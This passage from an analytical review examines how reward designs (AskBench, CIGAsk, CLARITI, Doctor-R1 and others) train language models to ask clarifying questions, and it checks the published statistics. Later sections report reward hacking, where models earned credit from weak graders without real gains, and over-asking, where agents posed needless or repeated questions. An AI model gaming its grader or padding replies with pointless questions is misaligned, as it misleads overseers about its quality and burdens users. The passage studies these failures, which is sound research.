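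Lin and colleagues say the results for context-seeking and hedging were mixed because these themes "involve subjective judgment" about when to ask or express doubt. The table gives little support for this. Without skills, context-seeking had the highest correlation of the seven themes and hedging had the second highest. If subjectivity were the main problem, agreement should have been low without skills too. The apparent harm from adding skills may be due to chance. With 81 tasks, a correlation of 0.153 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.2, a range that easily includes 0.253.

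The improvement in the last column is even less informative, because removing the tasks on which the two checklists disagreed most raises the correlation whatever caused the disagreements. The main text describes the removed items as containing very specific clinical details, such as exact doses. But according to the appendix, Lin and colleagues chose the tasks by the size of the disagreement and found on inspection that many of them involved such details.

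By a rough calculation, dropping the 10% of tasks with the largest gaps between two sets of scores would produce a correlation of about 0.2 even if the scores were unrelated, assuming both had the same bell-shaped distribution. The same procedure would be expected to raise the correlation for context-seeking from 0.153 to about 0.36, and the correlation across all themes from 0.228 to about 0.43. Lin and colleagues got 0.331 and 0.379, respectively. The removals alone can therefore account for the whole improvement, so the figures from before the removals are the ones to use.

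On 180 business reports about finding suppliers and products, JADE's scores agreed well with those of five human specialists, with a correlation of 0.858. This doesn't show that JADE would agree with experts on health questions, let alone on when an assistant should ask.

Jiang and colleagues are similarly cautious about automatic grading. They think a language model could plausibly score factual accuracy, reasoning and diagnosis, because scores from a method designed for this correlated with expert ratings of medical reasoning at 0.68 to 0.87. They still want to compare the model's scores with human ratings first, and they don't include information-seeking among the parts they expect a model to grade.

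## How is good asking turned into a training reward?

A developer can train a model directly on HealthBench's criteria, but the grader then awards points before anyone has answered the model's question. To train on whole conversations, researchers usually start with a complete request, hide part of it from the model, and give the hidden part to a user simulator that answers the model's questions. AskBench, CIGAsk, *Learning to Clarify* and CLARITI each use a different formula to turn the conversation into a reward, though all four train with GRPO or a close variant.

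### AskBench: points for every turn

Zhao and colleagues make their training examples the same way as AskBench's test questions. A language model deletes facts from a complete question with a known answer, and its list of the deleted facts becomes the rubric. For the ibuprofen question, the list might have four items: pregnancy, past stomach ulcers, asthma, and heart, liver or kidney disease.

During training, a second language model acts as the grader. It classifies each message as a question or an answer and identifies which items on the list each question asks about.

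| Turn | What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before the last | Answers | −2 |
| Before the last | Asks about none of the listed facts | −0.8 |
| Before the last | Asks about some of them | 0.8 |
| Before the last | Asks about all of them | 1 |
| Last | Answers correctly | 1 |
| Last | Answers wrongly | −1 |
| Last | Is still asking | −2 |

"Are you pregnant?" earns 0.8, and so does a question that covers three of the four items. "How long have you had the pain?" earns −0.8 because it isn't on the list, even though a pharmacist might well ask it.

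Zhao and colleagues don't say whether they add up the rewards from different turns, and that choice affects what the model learns. The table compares three conversations that all end in a correct answer on the last turn.

| Conversation | Sum | Average per turn |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about two facts, then the other two, then answers | 2.6 | 0.87 |
| Asks about all four facts, then answers | 2.0 | 1.00 |
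| Asks about all four facts, asks about them again, then answers | 3.0 | 1.00 |

With summed rewards, two partial questions earn more than one complete question, while averaging favors the complete question. The formula also counts items in the latest question even if the user has already supplied them, as the third conversation shows. Under summing, the model therefore earns the most by repeating itself, unless the grader excludes repeats.

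The −2 for answering early is also unclear. Suppose the model may take three turns and gets all the facts with its first question. Read literally, the formula would penalize the model for answering on the second turn, so it would do better to ask something pointless. Training probably didn't work this way, because the trained model seldom asked anything more once it had every listed fact. But every training request had something missing, so the model was never rewarded for recognising a clear request.

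### How much of AskBench's gain comes from asking?

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, on altered maths problems and medical exam questions. They tested it on 400 altered questions from four benchmarks, allowing up to three turns. Coverage is the share of answered cases in which the model first obtained every listed fact.

| Model | Accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, untrained | 0.332 | 0.214 |
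| Qwen2.5 7B, trained to imitate good dialogues | 0.425 | 0.579 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained with the reward | 0.615 | 0.679 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.495 | 0.118 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.567 | 0.124 |

Accuracy on the questions with missing facts rose by 28 points, from 0.332 to 0.615, but the model had also become better at answering complete questions. Its average accuracy on the four original benchmarks rose from 0.557 to 0.743. Removing facts therefore lowered its accuracy by about 22 points before training and about 13 afterwards. This suggests that better asking accounts for around 10 of the 28 points, and better answering for the rest. The split is only an estimate because the altered questions were a sample from each benchmark.

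The improvement on complete questions is surprising. On one set of medical exam questions, accuracy rose from 65.3% to 93.6%, almost level with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Practice on similar exam questions may explain some of this. Zhao and colleagues also used the same grader in training and testing, so the model may have learned to write answers that this grader accepts. However, two other graders agreed with this grader on 98% of final answers in a sample of 50 conversations.

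The graders agreed much less about questions, giving identical judgements only 60–80% of the time on turns before the last. The part of the reward meant to teach asking is therefore noisier than the part that teaches answering.

Coverage also predicts accuracy poorly. Gemini 2.5 Pro obtained every listed fact in only 12.4% of cases and still beat the imitation-trained model's accuracy by 14 points, which means many of the removed facts were inessential or easy to guess. Zhao and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen on questions with false claims added. On the questions with missing facts, its coverage was 0.807, well above the 0.679 of the model trained on that kind of question, but its accuracy was practically the same (0.617). Rewarding a model only when it obtains every listed fact may make users answer questions that don't improve the result.

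On 500 HealthBench conversations scored by the same grader, imitation training lowered the model's score from 0.526 to 0.247, while training with the reward raised it to 0.606. Zhao and colleagues cite this kind of poor generalization as their reason for using reinforcement learning. A model that copies dialogues full of questions may ask even when a rubric mostly rewards giving information, though they didn't test that explanation.

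### CIGAsk: did the user's reply help?

AskBench needs a list of missing facts for every training question. CIGAsk, the method Li, Wu and Meng (2026) propose in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, needs only the correct answer and a label for whether the question is ambiguous. Like the double-turn preference labels, it scores a clarifying question by what happens after the model asks it.

CIGAsk uses a frozen copy of the model, which doesn't change during training. The copy estimates the probability of the correct answer twice, once with the user's reply in the conversation and once without it. The information gain is

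$$\mathrm{IG}_t=\log P_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^*\mid h_t)-\log P_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^*\mid h_t\setminus u_t)$$

where $y^*$ is the correct answer, $h_t$ is the conversation up to and including the user's reply $u_t$, and $h_t\setminus u_t$ is the same conversation with the reply removed. Li and colleagues limit the gain to between −0.5 and 2, then multiply it by 0.3. A question can therefore earn between −0.15 and 0.6.

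In one of their examples, a user asks, "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" about a table with figures for 2018 and 2019. The trained model asks which period the user means, and the user says December 31, 2019. If this answer doubled the frozen copy's probability for the correct figure from 0.45 to 0.90 (invented numbers), the gain would be $\log 2\approx0.69$ and the reward for the question would be about 0.21. An untrained model instead asks, "Could you provide more context?" The user only repeats the original question, so the probability barely changes and the reward is close to zero.

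The gain can also be negative, so the model can lose reward for asking the right question if the simulated user answers it wrongly. In another case, the model asks which expense the user means. The user wants selling, general and administrative expenses, but a weak simulator replies "research and development". If the probability of the correct answer falls from 0.4 to 0.1, the gain is −1.39, which the limit raises to −0.5, and the question earns −0.15.

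This reward differs from the value of information. A reply that raises the probability of the correct answer from 1% to 5% gives a gain of 1.61, while one that raises it from 50% to 95% gives only 0.64. The second reply is far more useful to a model that must now answer, because after the first the model will probably still be wrong. CIGAsk partly makes up for this by also rewarding the final answer according to how many words it shares with the correct one.

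### The bonus for asking at the right time

Information gain neither rewards nor penalizes a model that never asks, so Li and colleagues add a bonus at the end of each conversation.

| Request | Model asks at least once | Model never asks |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| Clear | −0.30 | 0 |

In the example with two years, a model that asks about the period and then answers correctly receives 1 for the answer, 0.21 for the question and 0.30 as a bonus, for a total of 1.51. A model that guesses the right year gets 1 − 0.30 = 0.70, and one that guesses wrongly gets about −0.30. If the user had named the year, answering at once would earn 1, while asking a pointless question first would earn 0.70.

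These totals show which behaviour the design favours, but in training CIGAsk handles the final rewards and the questions' rewards separately. It compares the final rewards across conversations, as ordinary GRPO does, then compares the questions' rewards with one another. Ordinary GRPO gives every word in a conversation the same advantage, so a good question and a useless one receive the same credit. With the separate comparison, a good question can get more credit than a poor one that preceded the same correct answer.

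Li and colleagues tested the method mainly on 1,952 questions about company finances, with GPT-4o as the simulated user. They started from a version of Qwen2.5 7B already trained to imitate about 1,300 example conversations. The F1 scores are out of 100.

| Training | F1 | F1 when the model asked | Ambiguous questions on which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 58.1 | – | 0% |
| Reward for the answer only | 68.3 | 65.7 | 8.7% |
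| Answer and information gain | 73.6 | 73.3 | 17.1% |
| Answer and bonus | 74.4 | 70.0 | 76.3% |
| All three | 79.5 | 76.8 | 87.3% |

The bonus affects whether the model asks far more than information gain does. Without it, the model often wrote a question and then answered it itself, or restated the user's request as a statement, so the simulated user had nothing to respond to. Adding information gain to the bonus raised F1 by about five points overall and by about seven in conversations that included a question. The seven-point gain is less reliable because those conversations weren't the same for each model.

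Each figure comes from a single training run. When Li and colleagues changed the bonus from 0.30 to 0.10 or 0.50, F1 fell to about 70, lower than with no bonus. It would be odd for a small bonus and a large one both to do harm when a medium one helps so much, so differences between runs may be as large as the five points credited to information gain. The jump from 17% to 87% in how often the model asked is too big to be explained by such differences.

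Freezing the copy seems to matter too. When the model in training judged its own questions, F1 fell to 60.7 and it asked for clarification on only 23.3% of ambiguous questions. Li and colleagues argue that without a frozen copy, the reward drifts as the model changes.

The simulated user's quality also affects the result. Training with an open 7-billion-parameter simulator worked almost as well as training with GPT-4o, with an F1 of 78.3. With a 3-billion-parameter simulator, F1 dropped to 67.7 and the model asked on 46.2% of ambiguous questions. The larger simulator's replies matched the user's intent in all eight ambiguous cases checked, compared with one of eight for the smaller simulator. Real users also misunderstand questions and misremember facts, but Li and colleagues didn't train with human replies.

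To use CIGAsk on a question about ibuprofen, a developer would have to supply the correct advice for each simulated user and label whether the request is underspecified. Someone still has to decide that pregnancy changes the answer, even though CIGAsk doesn't require a list of the relevant conditions.

### Recovering the hidden details of a picture

Pranav M R and colleagues reward the model for the description it writes at the end of the conversation, without grading individual questions. The model's task is to describe a picture the user has in mind. The researchers take a detailed description of a photograph, split it into separate details, hide between 1 and 15 of them, and rewrite the rest as a short request. After asking its questions, the model writes a full description for an image generator, and a grader counts the hidden details in it.

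The recovered utility is

$$u_{\mathrm{rec}}=\frac{\sum_{i\in H}w_i\,\chi_i(y)}{\sum_{i\in H}w_i}$$

where $H$ is the set of hidden details, $w_i$ is the importance of detail $i$, and $\chi_i(y)$ is 1 if the final description $y$ contains it and 0 if not. Suppose the hidden details are a red car (importance 0.9), a cat on the left (0.6) and a crack in the pavement (0.3). A description with the car and the cat recovers 1.5 of 1.8, or 83%.

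In training, however, Pranav M R and colleagues gave every detail the same weight, which makes the reward in this example 67%. They report that the weighted and equal-weight rewards are almost perfectly correlated. One likely reason is that the researchers hide important details more often than trivial ones, so a model that asks about important things finds more of the missing details and earns a higher reward even with equal weights.

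The model gets no extra reward for details it could have guessed. If the user wants a car in a street scene and every attempt includes one because street scenes usually do, the car raises every attempt's reward equally, and GRPO cancels out the increase by comparing the attempts with each other. The remaining differences in reward come largely from the questions the model asked.

The team trained Qwen3-8B on 290 requests and tested it on 78 others. With one question for each hidden detail and a user who answered every question, recovery of those details rose from 27.7% to 78.2%. When the models had to write the description without asking questions, the trained model recovered 13.6% and the untrained one 14.8%. Training therefore improved the conversation rather than the model's guesses about what people want in pictures.

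Some users lose patience, so the researchers also simulated users who could stop answering at any point and who answered about two thirds of the questions on average. They trained one model with patient users and another with impatient ones. The table gives each model's gain over the untrained model, in percentage points.

| Test | Trained with patient users | Trained with impatient users |
|---|---|---|
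| Set number of questions, patient user | 50.6 | 48.7 |
| Set number of questions, impatient user | 40.7 | 37.6 |
| Model decides when to stop, patient user | 57.7 | 50.9 |
| Model decides when to stop, impatient user | 49.2 | 44.9 |

Training with impatient users was meant to teach the model to ask its most valuable questions first. It gave no advantage, even in tests with impatient users.

Training helps most when the model decides when to stop asking, but only because the untrained model does so badly there. With impatient users, the untrained model recovered about 13%, roughly what it managed without asking anything. The trained models also did worse in this setting than when they had to ask a set number of questions. They could ask up to two questions per hidden detail but stopped early, and their recovery was 7 to 13 points lower. With patient users, the model trained on patient users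 got answers to about two fewer questions per conversation, and the model trained on impatient users got answers to about five fewer.

This is unsurprising, since neither model had practised stopping. In training, the program always made them continue until they had asked one question per hidden detail or the user gave up. Letting them decide when to stop wouldn't be enough to fix this, because the reward doesn't penalize questions. A model could only gain by asking more, and would probably learn to use every question it was allowed.

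With the number of questions fixed, the models also learned to write longer ones, by 22 to 37 words on average, and the users' answers grew by seven to ten words. Each question was supposed to bring out a single detail, but a model can recover more within the same limit by putting more into each question. When Pranav M R and colleagues adjusted for the number of questions and the length of the messages, the advantage of training shrank to between 6 and 17 points. That adjustment may be too strict, since a clearer question can also be longer, but it suggests that much of the improvement came from longer exchanges. The team also tested the model trained with patient users on human participants, who could judge whether the longer exchanges were worthwhile.

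### CLARITI: questions that matter and that users can answer

A user may not know the answer to a relevant question. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) accounted for this in the reward for CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model that asks about incomplete bug reports. CLARITI asks all its questions at once, then a separate AI agent reads the replies and tries to fix the bug. The fix counts as successful if the software passes its tests.

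The researchers could have used successful repairs as the reward. But each attempt involves up to 30 steps by the agent, which made this too expensive, and a failed repair doesn't reveal which question was at fault. They rewarded four properties of the questions instead:

$$r=\tfrac14\left(r_{\text{non-redundancy}}+r_{\text{diversity}}+r_{\text{answerability}}+r_{\text{relevance}}\right)$$

Non-redundancy is the share of questions whose answers aren't already in the report. Diversity is the share that aren't near copies of other questions, including those CLARITI asks about other faults. Answerability is the share whose answers appear in the complete version of the report, which is a rough guide to what the person reporting the fault would know. Relevance is the average importance of the kind of information the questions ask for. The grader checks the properties in this order, and a set of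 questions that scores too low on one gets no credit for it or for the later ones.

Suppose CLARITI asks three questions, none redundant or generic, but the user can answer only two. If the average relevance of the three is 0.6 (the relevance scores here are invented), the reward is (1 + 1 + 0.67 + 0.6)/4, or 0.82. If CLARITI drops the unanswerable question and the other two have an average relevance of 0.7, the reward rises to 0.93. Adding a weaker question lowers the reward because every part of the reward is a share or an average. In AskBench, a question earns the maximum only if it covers everything on the list.

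Vijayvargiya and colleagues estimated the importance of different kinds of information by removing them from 700 bug reports and measuring how well the presence of each kind predicted a successful fix. Error messages and similar evidence received about 34% of the total predictive weight, details of how to implement the fix 18%, and the expected behaviour 10.5%. The margins of error overlap, so the ranking is tentative.

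They argue that these weights are necessary because people most often leave out less important information. They write that 65% of incomplete reports lack the expected behaviour and 33% lack error information, but their table reverses these figures. If the table is correct, the most commonly missing information is also the most important, and much of this argument fails.

The main test used 250 incomplete reports, with simulated replies drawn from the complete ones.

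| Source of questions | Successful repairs | Questions per report |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Complete report, no questions needed | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI leads GPT-5 by only three repairs out of 250, so the two are effectively tied. The main difference is that CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions. A larger share of its questions sought error information (26.4%, compared with 10.2% of GPT-5's). When a bug put unwanted spaces in a PDF, CLARITI asked for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output. GPT-5 asked, among other things, whether the spaces were explicit or came from the typesetting system's internal spacing, which most users wouldn't know.

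Without the relevance part of the reward, success fell to 32.0%, but with only 250 reports, that drop could plausibly be due to chance. Without the answerability part, success fell to 24.4%, barely better than asking nothing. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions do harm by cluttering the information the agent receives. But the answerability score fell only from 0.373 to 0.341, and GPT-5 Nano reached 29.6% success with a score of 0.339, so something else must have made that version of CLARITI so much worse.

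Even after training, the average answerability score was well below a half. The complete report is also only a proxy for what the user knows. A user who never mentioned a stack trace may be able to produce one in seconds, and another may have pasted one into the original report without understanding it.

### Doctor-R1: simulated consultations

In medical consultations, a model can ask sensible questions and still say something dangerous. In *Doctor-R1*, Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B in consultations with simulated patients, using one reward for each message and another for the final diagnosis.

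A grader scores every message on eight qualities: safety, reasoning, medical accuracy, completeness, information gathering, faithfulness to an expert standard, empathy and clarity, and humility. The reward for a message is

$$R_{\text{turn}}=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if safety is too low}\\-0.75 & \text{otherwise, if reasoning or accuracy is too low}\\\sum_i w_iS_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $S_i$ is the score for quality $i$ and $w_i$ its weight. The first two lines prevent a kind tone from making up for harmful advice. At the end, the model receives 1 for a correct diagnosis, 0.5 for a partly correct one and 0 for a wrong one.

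Good questions therefore earn credit directly, by raising the score for information gathering, and indirectly, by making a correct diagnosis more likely. The direct credit is probably small, since information gathering would contribute at most an eighth of a message's reward if all eight weights were equal.

Lai and colleagues tested several versions on HealthBench. These are the scores out of 100 for the two themes closest to missing circumstances.

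| Version | Context-seeking | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 16.4 | 25.3 |
| Imitation only | 22.8 | 29.1 |
| Doctor-R1 without the reward for each message | 25.2 | 32.8 |
| Doctor-R1 | 26.4 | 33.7 |

The reward for each message, the only part that credits a question directly, added 1.2 points on context-seeking conversations. Imitation alone had already provided about six of the ten points gained. The message reward added eight points on the communication theme.

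Doctor-R1's overall HealthBench score rose by 11.2 points, slightly more than its score on the context-seeking theme, which doesn't measure only asking. The results therefore don't show that the training improved asking more than it improved the model's other skills.

The before-and-after comparison is more trustworthy than the comparison with other companies' models. Lai and colleagues list an overall score of 33.2 for Baichuan-M2, but none of its seven theme scores is above 28.3. An average can't be higher than all of its components, so at least some of those figures must be wrong. Grok 4's scores have the same problem.

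MAQuE, a benchmark in which the model conducts the whole consultation, measures asking more directly. The relevance of the model's questions rose from 74.1 to 87.5 out of 100, their coverage from 33.5 to 38.5, and its diagnostic accuracy from 49% to 60%. Without the reward for each message, coverage was 36.1 and accuracy 52%. The reward for each message therefore seems to help more in consultations than the results on HealthBench's single replies suggest.

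Broader questioning doesn't guarantee a better diagnosis. GPT-5 had the highest accuracy on MAQuE (67%) but one of the lowest coverage scores (29.5). A model that knows more can sometimes reach the right answer with fewer facts, as Gemini did on AskBench. Under a reward for coverage alone, GPT-5 would have scored below the untrained Qwen3-8B.

### Training on HealthBench's own criteria

Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, trained models directly on the criteria that physicians wrote for HealthBench, using 4,000 of its conversations for training and the other 1,000 for testing. The usual reward is the share of available points that a reply earns. This matches HealthBench's own score, except that all the weights are positive, so a model loses no points for an unnecessary question.

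Lan and colleagues compare this combined reward with one that uses a single class of criteria at a time. For example, the model trains first on completeness, then in turn on accuracy, instruction following, context awareness and communication quality, before repeating the cycle.

The rubric for the newborn's vaccinations shows how this could affect asking. It has 11 positive points for context awareness and 6 for accuracy. With the combined reward, a reply that only asks about the country and earlier vaccines scores 11/17, or 0.65, and one that only gives the British schedule scores 0.35. With separate stages, the reply that asks scores 1 in the context-awareness stage and 0 in the accuracy stage, and the reply that gives the schedule scores the reverse. If a rubric had 40 points for medical content and only 5 for a question, asking would barely change the combined reward. In a separate context-awareness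 stage, the reward would depend on the question, but the model might then stop giving information until a later stage rewarded it again.

Training in stages raised overall scores slightly, from 0.556 to 0.576 for the smallest model (1.7 billion parameters) and from 0.762 to 0.788 for the largest (14 billion). Lan and colleagues attribute this partly to larger differences between replies. When they sampled 16 replies to each request, the variance of the reward was 0.20 for context awareness and 0.10 for all the criteria combined. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so shrinking all the differences equally would leave the advantages unchanged. The stages probably help more by changing which replies get higher rewards.

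Neither set of scores shows whether the models learned to ask. The main results aren't broken down by class, and even a separate score for context awareness wouldn't isolate asking. The scores also aren't comparable with Doctor-R1's, because Lan and colleagues trained on the same kind of criteria the benchmark uses and mainly used Qwen3-32B to judge the replies. Both teams trained Qwen3-8B, but Lan and colleagues report about 0.75 out of 1, while Doctor-R1 scored 36 out of 100.

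## Do these rewards make models ask too often?

Some of these rewards do make models ask too often. After training with AskBench's reward, a small model that had answered every clear request directly began asking questions about some of them. CIGAsk's main model asks about roughly one clear request in four, even though its reward penalizes this. But two other models trained with the same reward ask about fewer than one in twenty, so a reward for asking doesn't have to cause over-asking.

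### Three measures of over-asking

| Measure | Example of a needless question | What the measure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| How often the model asks on clear requests | Asking a man about his health after he has described it fully | How common clear requests are |
| How often it asks again after it has every listed fact | Asking about ulcers a second time | Irrelevant questions asked before it has all the facts |
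| What share of the requests it asks about needed a question | The same as in the first row | Pointless questions on underspecified requests |

The third measure comes closest to what users experience. Even if a model rarely asks questions about clear requests, most of its questions can still be unnecessary if nearly all the requests it receives are clear.

### AskBench's eight clear tasks

Zhao and colleagues tested their two trained copies of Qwen2.5 7B and other models on IN3's vague and clear tasks, allowing up to three turns.

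| Model | Vague tasks on which it asked | Clear tasks it answered directly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.118 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.177 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, untrained | 0.647 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained on missing facts | 0.941 | 0.625 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained on false claims | 1.000 | 0.500 |

The paper doesn't give the number of tasks, but the test probably had 8 clear tasks and 17 vague ones. Apart from rounding, every rate in the last column is a multiple of one eighth, and every rate for vague tasks is a multiple of one seventeenth. If those counts are right, the model trained on missing facts asked a question on three clear tasks, and the model trained on false claims asked one on four.

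The two trained models therefore differ by a single task, and the difference reversed when Zhao and colleagues allowed only two turns. The size of the drop is also very uncertain, since a result of three in eight has a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 76%. The direction is more believable, because the untrained Qwen, GPT-4.1 and Gemini asked on none of the clear tasks in either version of the test, while both trained models asked on at least three in each.

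A model can ask about vague tasks without bothering users who have been clear. When limited to two turns, Gemini asked on 12 of the 17 vague tasks, up from 2 with a longer limit, and GPT-4.1 asked on 11, up from 3. Both still answered every clear task directly. It isn't obvious why the shorter limit made them ask so much more.

Zhao and colleagues treat direct answers as a secondary measure of efficiency. They describe the drop as a cautious bias that a developer could tune according to how burdensome interaction is, but they didn't try this.

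### Questions after the model knows enough

AskBench has much more data on the other side effect. The table shows the share of conversations in which the model asked at least one more question after resolving everything on the list.

| Test | Untrained | Trained on missing facts | Trained on false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with missing facts | 0.003 | 0.030 | 0.141 |
| Maths problems that lack one fact | 0.005 | 0.097 | 0.354 |
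| Questions with false claims | 0.008 | 0.210 | 0.463 |
| Medical exam questions with false claims | 0.007 | 0.511 | 0.688 |

These redundancy rates make models that gather little information look better than they are. A model can ask a redundant question only after it has resolved the whole list, and the untrained model did that for 19% of the questions with false claims, compared with 89% for the model trained on false claims. Dividing the trained model's redundancy rate by 89% shows that it asked another question about 52% of the time once it had nothing left to resolve. The same calculation gives about 71% on the medical exam questions.

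The rates are highest for false claims, where no facts are missing and the model only has to correct the user. In one example from the paper, a user wrongly believes that the diabetes drug metformin works by stimulating insulin, and asks why low blood sugar is uncommon with it. The assistant corrects the mistake, then asks the user to confirm that the question is about metformin, which the user has already named. It answers only after the user confirms, though it could have corrected the mistake and answered in one message.

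The extra questions didn't lead to better answers. The model trained on false claims asked more than twice as many redundant questions as the model trained on missing facts, but on questions with false claims it was right less often, 54.8% of the time compared with 62.8%.

### How many of CIGAsk's questions are necessary?

CIGAsk's main model asks a clarifying question in response to 87.3% of ambiguous requests, but also to 26.0% of clear ones. Li and colleagues tested it on finance questions, only 16% of which are ambiguous.

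Of 1,000 such requests, 160 are ambiguous and 840 are clear. The model asks about 140 of the ambiguous requests and 218 of the clear ones, so only 140 of the 358 requests it asks about, or 39%, needed a question. In general, the share is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of requests that are ambiguous, $r$ is the rate of asking on ambiguous requests and $f$ is the rate on clear ones.

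With the same two rates, the share of the model's questions that were needed would be 77% if half the requests were ambiguous and 15% if only 5% were. A test set with equal numbers of ambiguous and clear requests can therefore make a model seem much more selective than users would find it. Herlihy and colleagues' classifier found critical gaps in just over 23% of real chatbot queries. At that rate, about half of this model's questions would be needed.

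The table shows the formula's results for other models and methods, assuming that 16% of requests are ambiguous. The first two methods use a prompt without extra training. FATA ("first ask, then answer") tells the model to ask before it answers, and ReAct lets it choose at each turn whether to ask or answer.

| Method and model | Asks on ambiguous requests | Asks on clear requests | Share that needed a question |
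|---|---|---|---|
| FATA, Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 16% |
| ReAct, Qwen2.5 7B | 32.9% | 41.0% | 13% |
| CIGAsk, Qwen2.5 3B | 53.9% | 17.9% | 36% |
| CIGAsk, Qwen2.5 7B | 87.3% | 26.0% | 39% |
| CIGAsk, Zephyr 7B | 71.2% | 4.4% | 76% |
| CIGAsk, Gemma 2 9B | 81.3% | 3.1% | 83% |

With the FATA prompt, the model asked every time and had an F1 score of 17.7 out of 100, compared with 31.2 when it answered immediately. With ReAct, it asked more often on clear requests than on ambiguous ones, which is worse than choosing at random.

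The wording of a prompt can greatly affect how often a model asks questions. In AskBench, Zhao and colleagues used a version of FATA that tells the model to answer directly if it already has all the key information. With that version, the model answered every clear IN3 task without asking.

Among the trained models, the starting model made the biggest difference to how often they asked questions when a request was clear. Qwen asked on 26% of clear requests, while Gemma and Zephyr, after the same training, asked on 3–4%. Each figure comes from a single training run, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

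Qwen also asked less often outside finance. On two sets of ordinary factual questions, it responded with a question of its own to 5.6% of one set and 9.4% of the other. Some of the model's questions were sensible. When a user wanted to know who won the Oscar for best director "this month", it asked which year they meant.

### Why does training lead to over-asking?

A likely cause of AskBench's side effects is that its training data contained no clear requests, so a model could learn what to ask but not when to answer without asking.

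A reward can also give credit for asking without penalizing needless questions. Lan and colleagues' training on HealthBench's criteria does this, as does the reward for recovering hidden details of a picture.

CIGAsk's result is harder to explain. Adding its bonus raised the rate of asking about clear requests from 3.6% to 26.0%, even though the bonus deducts 0.30 for asking about a clear request and 84% of the training requests were clear.

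The model can't always tell which requests are clear. Suppose it faces requests that look alike to it, and a share $p$ of them are ambiguous. On an ambiguous request, asking earns 0.30 instead of −0.30, a gain of 0.60. On a clear one, asking earns −0.30 instead of 0, a loss of 0.30. Asking therefore raises the average bonus if

$$0.60\,p>0.30\,(1-p),\quad\text{or}\quad p>\tfrac13$$

So the bonus favours asking even when nearly two thirds of such requests are clear. A good question also improves the final answer. If that raises the expected score for an ambiguous request by 0.5, as it might when the user could mean either of two years, asking has the higher expected score when more than about 21% of such requests are ambiguous.

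If Li and colleagues had also awarded 0.30 for answering a clear request directly, the threshold from the bonus alone would have been 50%. GRPO rescales rewards within each group of replies, so a trained model won't follow these thresholds exactly, but they show why a penalty can fail to prevent over-asking.

Making the whole bonus larger or smaller doesn't change the one-third threshold, because the gain and the loss scale together. In the experiments, the rate of asking on clear requests showed no steady trend as the bonus increased. It was 17.5% with a bonus of 0.10, 26.0% with 0.30 and 18.8% with 0.50. Gemma and Zephyr were trained with the same thresholds as Qwen, so they may have been better at recognising clear requests.

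### Do models add questions just to collect points?

Reward hacking means that a model raises its reward without getting better at what the reward was meant to encourage. For example, a model could pad every reply with questions in case one matches a criterion.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, looked for hacking in models trained on medical and science rubrics. One language model graded the replies during training, and three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) regraded them. At regular intervals, the researchers identified the criteria on which the trained model had newly started to earn credit and calculated what share of that credit all three stronger graders rejected.

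When the weak model GPT-4o-mini graded the medical replies during training, the rejected share rose from 39% to 65%. With a better grader, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both graders mistakenly gave credit when a reply met only part of a criterion, merely implied what the criterion required, or was on the right topic but didn't make the required point.

A criterion about asking could fail in the same ways. If it requires questions about both pregnancy and past ulcers, a careless grader might accept a reply that asks only about pregnancy. The grader might also count a general warning to pregnant women as a question about whether the user is pregnant.

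Training with a better grader, GPT-OSS-120B, didn't solve the whole problem. Judges shown the rubric preferred the trained model's medical replies on 85.8% of requests, but judges not shown it preferred the original model's on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's replies gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness.

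Mahmoud and colleagues suspect, but don't claim to have proved, that this happens because rubrics mostly reward a reply for what it includes. Criteria of this kind carried 90.2% of the weight in the rubrics they analysed and 76.1% in HealthBench, while criteria that penalize errors or unwanted content carried 8.6% and 22.5%.

A criterion like "Asks which country the family lives in" also rewards a reply for containing something, so a model could plausibly learn to add questions as it learned to add facts. Mahmoud and colleagues don't report a case of this, but they tracked the length of replies and the number of factual claims, not the number of questions. AskBench's redundant questions could be an example, since its reward formula may give credit for asking about the same fact twice. The model could also have learned the habit from requests that always had something wrong with them.

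### Needless questions in long tasks

Over-asking also occurs in commercial models whose training is not public. *LHAW* tested five such models from late 2025 as agents on 285 incomplete tasks, covering office work, repairs to software and the use of online tools. The language model that labelled faults in the agents' questions looked for three signs of over-asking:

- The agent repeats a question or asks for something the user has already said.
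- It asks about information that is still in the task description.
- It asks at least three questions and gains little from them.

Among trials with questions, GPT-5.2 had the highest rate at 38%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 22%, Claude Opus 4.5 at 15%, Gemini 3 Pro at 12% and Gemini 3 Flash at 8%.

On the online-tool tasks, GPT-5.2 asked roughly 480 questions in 300 trials and Sonnet asked 186. Being able to ask raised the success rate of both by the same 32 percentage points, so GPT-5.2's additional questions seem to have achieved very little. (An agent counts as successful on a task if at least one of three attempts succeeds.)

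But asking often helped with software repairs. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of those trials, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. Sonnet asked in only 11%, and its rate stayed at 79%. A developer who compared the two models only on needless questions would miss this difference.

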